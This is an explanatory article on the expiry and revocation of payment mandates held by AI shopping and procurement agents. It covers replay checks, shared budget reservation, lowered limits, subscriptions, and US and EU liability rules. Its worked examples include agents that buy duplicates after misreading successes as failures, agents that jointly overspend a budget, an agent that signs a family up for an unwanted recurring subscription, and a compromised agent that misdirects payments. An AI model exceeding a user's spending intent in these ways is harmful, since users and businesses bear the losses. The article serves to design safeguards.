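The delay is negligible: at 10,000 requests a second, the whole procedure took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. Roughly 2.5 of those were spent checking the signature, which any verifier has to do anyway. The records took up about 12 megabytes, but the test lasted only ten seconds and so covered at most 100,000 requests. At the same rate of about 120 bytes each, a wallet company with a million purchases a month would need about 120 megabytes to store each month's records.

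The larger drawback is reduced availability. If the program can't read its records, it has to refuse the payment, because otherwise it might approve a repeat payment. If the wallet company has a fault during a 20-minute sale, the agent will miss the sale.

Lan and colleagues suggest tolerating differences of up to five seconds between computers' clocks. In their published procedure, a mandate is valid for 60 seconds, and the program deletes its number 60 seconds after the first use. With the tolerance added, an agent that paid in the first second could use the same mandate to pay again a minute later, just after the program deleted the number. Keeping each number at least five seconds longer would prevent this.

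The check doesn't help if the agent signs a new mandate for every attempt. AP2 lets the agent sign closed mandates with its own key, so an agent that mistakes each successful order for a failure could produce ten mandates with ten different numbers. So somebody also has to count the purchases made under the user's original open mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, treats both rules as requirements: a closed mandate may pay only once, and an agent may reuse an open one only within its recurrence and budget limits.

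Labels that mark repeated attempts at an order give shops a similar defence. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain why this works less well for agents than for ordinary software. After a timeout, ordinary software repeats the same request, but an agent may change the request, split it in two or switch to another tool. Our agent might decide that the first shop's website is broken and buy the shoes from a second shop, which has no record of the label. A limit of one pair across all shops would prevent the second purchase, provided that whoever keeps the count treats the first pair as bought until the first shop says it wasn't.

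### Two agents and one budget

Agents can overspend together even if none breaks a rule, as the family's three shoe-buying agents did. Reserving money before spending it prevents this. *Provable Authority*, a design from the identity company ChainIT, gives an invented example. A business lets its procurement agent spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. With $5,000 left for the month, two requests for $4,000 arrive at the same moment. Each is below both the payment limit and the remaining balance. A system that checked both against the balance before recording either would pay $8,000.

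ChainIT's ledger handles the requests one at a time. It checks the first request against the $5,000 and, in the same step, reserves $4,000. The second request fails because only $1,000 remains. The system then issues a credential for the first request that works once, for that exact payment, and expires within seconds or minutes. If the bank confirms the payment, the ledger records the reserved money as spent. If the bank confirms that the payment failed, the ledger can release the money. If the bank doesn't respond, the system has to find out what happened before anyone tries the payment again.

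ChainIT describes its own product here and reports no test of it. Khan's experiment with three agents offers some independent support, since they stayed within their shared cap once they took turns reserving.

The drawback is that nobody can use reserved money for anything else. Suppose the first payment times out at four on a Friday afternoon, and the bank can't confirm until Monday whether it went through. The second supplier waits all weekend to be paid, even if the first payment failed. Releasing the money automatically after an hour would end the wait, but the agent could then spend the same $4,000 twice. ChainIT's design lets reservations expire, which is safe only if nobody has submitted the payment yet.

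A shared ledger also puts all requests in one queue, and no agent can pay while the ledger is down. The business could do without a shared ledger by giving two agents separate budgets of $2,500 each, but then neither could pay a $4,000 bill, even though $5,000 was available in total.

### A limit lowered during negotiations

A business authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on office furniture until 5 p.m. The agent reads the limit at 10 a.m. and starts negotiating with suppliers. At 10:20 a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. At 10:30 the agent, which has not seen the correction, accepts an offer of $16,000, hours before its permission expires.

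The manager can't edit the signed mandate and has to issue a new one. The old mandate stays valid until it expires or someone withdraws it. In ChainIT's design, every change to a permission is a new entry linked to the previous one, and the system checks the current state when a payment comes in. For a small payment to a known supplier, the system may rely on a recent status report, but a report from 10:19 would still allow the $16,000 payment at 10:30. ChainIT therefore calls for a live check on large payments, new payees and transfers that are hard to reverse. These payments stop whenever the status service is unavailable.

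Even a live check comes too late if it happens only at payment. By then the agent has accepted the offer, and the business may owe the supplier $16,000 whether or not its own system releases the money. The acceptance needs a check too, which is harder to arrange because the supplier controls one side of the conversation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that when agents from different organisations interact, some failures are beyond any one organisation's controls.

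The records may not reveal the mistake either. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of records shared between agents and businesses, shows that a check on an early offer and the acceptance of revised terms can both be recorded with no evidence connecting them. In the furniture example, one log might show that a $9,500 offer passed the limit check at 10:25, and another that the agent accepted an offer at 10:30. A reader could easily take the first entry as approval of the second. To prevent this, the acceptance should identify the exact versions of the offer and the limit.

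Sometimes a payment falls due before anyone can verify the latest instruction. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money can go to the wrong recipient in the meantime. In its example, an agent must make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved one replacement recipient for each payment and a rule that at most one recipient may change. The payer then decides to redirect the 12-unit payment, but the payment system can't yet confirm this choice.

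The system could enforce the rule by capping the total of redirected payments at 12 units, the smallest cap that allows every permitted change. A compromised agent could then send the 12-unit payment to the old recipient and redirect all three 4-unit payments, so all 24 units would go to the wrong people. If the system instead allows one redirected payment of any size, the agent can misdirect at most 16 units: the 12-unit payment and one 4-unit payment. No rule can lower this total without more information, because the payer also approved a plan that redirects one 4-unit payment.

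The benefit of counting payments depends on their amounts. Zheng and colleagues found that counting cut the largest possible misdirected sum by 10–17% in two exploratory sets of payments, but by less than 3% across 760 other test cases. Waiting for confirmation would cut that sum to zero but make some payments late.

### Orders accepted just before expiry

A shop accepts our shopper's order at 8:55 on 1 December, five minutes before the permission ends, and charges the card when it ships the shoes on 3 December. The charge comes two days after expiry, but the agent placed the order in time. If the wallet company refused the charge, the shop would lose money on a valid order, and shops might stop accepting agents' orders near a deadline. It makes more sense for expiry to stop new orders and leave existing ones payable, up to the total the agent accepted. If the shop added $9 for delivery,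 the user would have to approve the extra.

This requires a reliable record of when the shop accepted the order. A faulty or dishonest agent could backdate its timestamp, and the shop has a reason to make a late sale look on time. The wallet company's record of when it released the payment token is a useful check on both.

Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent also depends on how far the operation has progressed. For a shopping order, the stages are as follows.

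| State of the order when the permission ends | What the end of the permission prevents | What someone still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not sent it | The purchase | Nothing |
| The agent has sent it but has no reply | A second attempt | Ask the shop, and keep the money reserved until it answers |
| The shop has accepted it but not charged for it | New orders | Pay the agreed total or ask the shop to cancel |
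| The shop has charged for it | New orders | Return the goods or dispute the charge, if the user doesn't want them |

### Subscriptions that outlast the permission

A family asks an agent to find a particular film for Saturday night and allows one purchase of up to $15 before midnight. The cheapest offer is a free trial that becomes an $18 monthly subscription after a week. The agent accepts it. The first charge is zero, which is within the price cap, and the agent makes only one purchase. The permission expires at midnight, but the subscription renews every month and costs the family $216 a year.

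The expiry date doesn't affect these charges because the streaming company, not the agent, charges the card under its own agreement with the customer. The study of replaced payment cards suggests that people often fail to cancel subscriptions they chose themselves, and this family may not even know it has one.

One remedy is to exclude any offer that renews unless the user has specifically allowed subscriptions. If they have, the system can compare the price cap with the total the user would owe before they could first cancel, so a one-year contract at $18 a month would count as $216. Both rules depend on the software recognising the renewal terms, which may be in small print.

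A card number that works for a single purchase is a second safeguard, because the streaming company's next charge should fail. But a failed charge doesn't end the contract, and the company might still claim the money. The block would also cut off a subscription that the family had come to like. As a gentler option, the message that announces the end of a permission could list every active subscription that the agent started, with a link to cancel each one.

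### Revoking everything that followed from a permission

On Thursday, a family's grocery agent places a job in a delivery company's queue for Saturday morning. The parents cancel the agent on Friday evening, and the app confirms the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and shuts down the program. But the delivery company's software doesn't check the token again, so the groceries still arrive on Saturday.

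Zhu and Wang use a similar case to argue that a confirmed cancellation, a revoked token and a stopped program don't prove, even together, that an agent's authority has ended. Their procedure first marks the original permission as ended, so that nobody can issue anything new under it. Every company that could still accept an order then blocks orders that depend on this permission. Each company also goes through its queued jobs, reservations and credentials, and either closes them or records that it accepted them before the block. The system compares the messages that companies sent each other with those they received, to check for orders still in transit. It reports success only when all the records agree.

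Work can continue past an expiry date if it has another valid basis. For example, if the grandparents have separately authorised the same delivery agent, it can keep buying for them, but only once the system has explicitly linked those purchases to their permission.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on a small set of scripted cases, without real outside companies. Two runs that only sent a cancellation still accepted a late scheduled job, as did one that only ended the original permission. Two runs that also used barriers rejected it, and so did one with a restart and one with an outdated process. These runs show how a late order can be accepted and how a barrier stops it, but not that the procedure would work across dozens of shops.

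The other companies have to do most of the work, which includes recording the permission behind every job, setting up the barrier and reporting back. If one of them is offline or has no way to answer, the system must record the outcome as "indeterminate" and can't change it to success just because time has passed. AP2 has no message for withdrawing a mandate, so a wallet company would need additional agreements with merchants to do any of this.

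### Who bears the loss in the United States

When these controls fail, who bears the loss under American law depends on how the agent paid. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the rules between users and their banks are largely settled, but those between users and agent providers are not.

Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, consumers who give someone else their account credentials generally bear the loss from that person's transfers, even those that exceed their instructions. Mondaq applies the same reasoning to AI agents. This changes once the consumer tells the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised. An expiry date in a mandate the bank never sees probably doesn't count as notice. A user whose agent keeps paying from a bank account after the deadline therefore has reason to contact the bank as well as cancel in the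 app. For regular payments, Regulation E also lets consumers stop the next one by notifying the bank at least three business days ahead.

Credit cards offer more protection. Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a purchase is authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority can arise when the cardholder's conduct led others to believe the agent could buy. An agent that shows a shop a valid mandate may well have apparent authority, even if the user lowered the limit ten minutes earlier.

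The cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Someone who refuses a second pair of shoes would have a reasonable case. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits the customer and the merchant usually bears the loss. Mondaq warns that customers who just dislike what an agent chose have an incentive to dispute the charge on these grounds, and that a merchant with many disputes risks penalties or losing its payment processing.

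Businesses have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it. The business that corrected its agent's limit to $10,000 in its own system, but not at the bank, would probably have to cover a mistaken $16,000 wire.

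None of these laws settles whether the agent's provider must compensate the user. A court would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A Mondaq article describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight meeting all of the user's conditions but leaving only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. Permission to buy "in the November sales" could cause a similar dispute over an order placed on 2 December, and an exact expiry date would avoid that dispute.

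Visa's new requirements may make such disputes easier to resolve. An agent provider must register with the network, authenticate the user, verify the instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records. If the user set an end date, those controls should presumably include it. A provider that complies will probably avoid Visa's penalties, but the customer can still sue it for breach of contract.

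Large merchants can pass the risk to agent providers by contract, while smaller ones may lack the bargaining power to do so. Retailers can also try to pass it to the shopper. According to PYMNTS, Target already treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

### Consent under European law

Under PSD2 in the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank or other payment provider. Payers can withdraw consent to a series of payments, which makes any later payment in the series unauthorised. The provider generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. Payers may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misuses a lost or stolen card, and the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

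An expiry date could therefore have more legal effect in Europe than under Regulation E. If the date is part of the consent the user gave the payment provider, the user has not consented to a purchase made after it. The argument is weaker if the date was recorded only in the agent's app. PSD2 predates purchasing agents, and a bad purchase that meets all the user's formal conditions would probably count as authorised.

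A payer can also request a refund within eight weeks if a merchant starts a payment under an authorisation that didn't specify the amount, and charges more than the payer could reasonably have expected. A family that didn't know about the streaming subscription might try this, but its claim would be weak if the terms the agent accepted clearly stated $18 a month.

When a customer denies authorising a payment, PSD2 requires the provider to prove that it authenticated and correctly recorded the transaction. A record that someone used the payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

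### What a mandate proves

A valid signature on an unexpired mandate proves that the holder of the signing key approved the mandate's conditions and that nobody has changed them since. If the key belongs to the user, this is good evidence of what the user approved. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to hold the key, in which case a court would also have to trust the provider's account of what appeared on the approval screen.

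A signed mandate doesn't prove that the permission is still in force, since the user may have revoked it or the agent may have used up the budget. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, adds that a signed mandate doesn't show whether the basket matched the person's request. If a user asks for waterproof shoes and the agent records only a model and a price, the mandate will be valid even if that model isn't waterproof.

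An expired mandate still proves what the user allowed while it was in force. It is the shop's best evidence for the order that the shop accepted at 8:55, even though the mandate had expired by the time of the charge. It would help the user if the shop had accepted the order at 9:02, because it shows that the permission had already ended. The mandate doesn't record when the shop accepted the order, so the parties also need the receipt and the wallet company's log.

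Companies should therefore keep mandates long after they expire. PSD2 gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and a wallet company that deleted mandates on expiry might have no evidence when a complaint arrived. Keeping them reduces privacy, because a year of stored mandates reveals what a household hoped to buy and how much it was willing to pay, as well as what it bought.

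### The Legal Context Protocol

A mandate doesn't specify many of the agent's choices. In the Lisbon errand, the user set the $800 budget, but the agent chose the non-refundable flight. If the user falls ill and wants the money back, the dispute will be about who accepted the no-refund condition.

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is a proposed way to record the terms of such purchases. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, launched it on 24 June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors, according to the association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* justifies the proposal on the grounds that software agents may leave no record of who agreed to what, whereas people making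 a deal leave messages, drafts and often a signed contract.

Under the Legal Context Protocol, a merchant puts a file at a standard address on its website. The protocol's *The Standard* requires only one field in this file, which points to the merchant's legal terms. Under the protocol's *Level 1*, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with the purchase has consented to them without signing anything. The merchant can also publish a digital fingerprint of the terms. If the fingerprint is stored with the order, it can be used later to prove which version applied, as long as somebody has kept a copy of the terms. For expensive purchases, the agent can sign its acceptance.

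PYMNTS presents LCP as a response to the broader lack of a record showing which decisions the shopper approved and which the agent made alone. For the Lisbon flight, the core file could help show that the fare was non-refundable and that the agent went ahead, but not whether the user knew. Finding that out would require comparing the accepted terms with the user's mandate and any later approvals. If the mandate and approvals mention an $800 limit but nothing about refunds, the agent probably made the choice alone.

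A record of accepted terms may also help the merchant more than the user, because at the basic level the agent's purchase counts as consent. It isn't clear that a court would hold a shopper to terms that only software had read. An agent provider could reduce this uncertainty by recording whether the user or the agent chose each important term, such as a refund condition or an automatic renewal. The published terms could also prevent some disputes, since an agent that reads the streaming company's terms before signing up can find the $18 renewal and decline the free trial.
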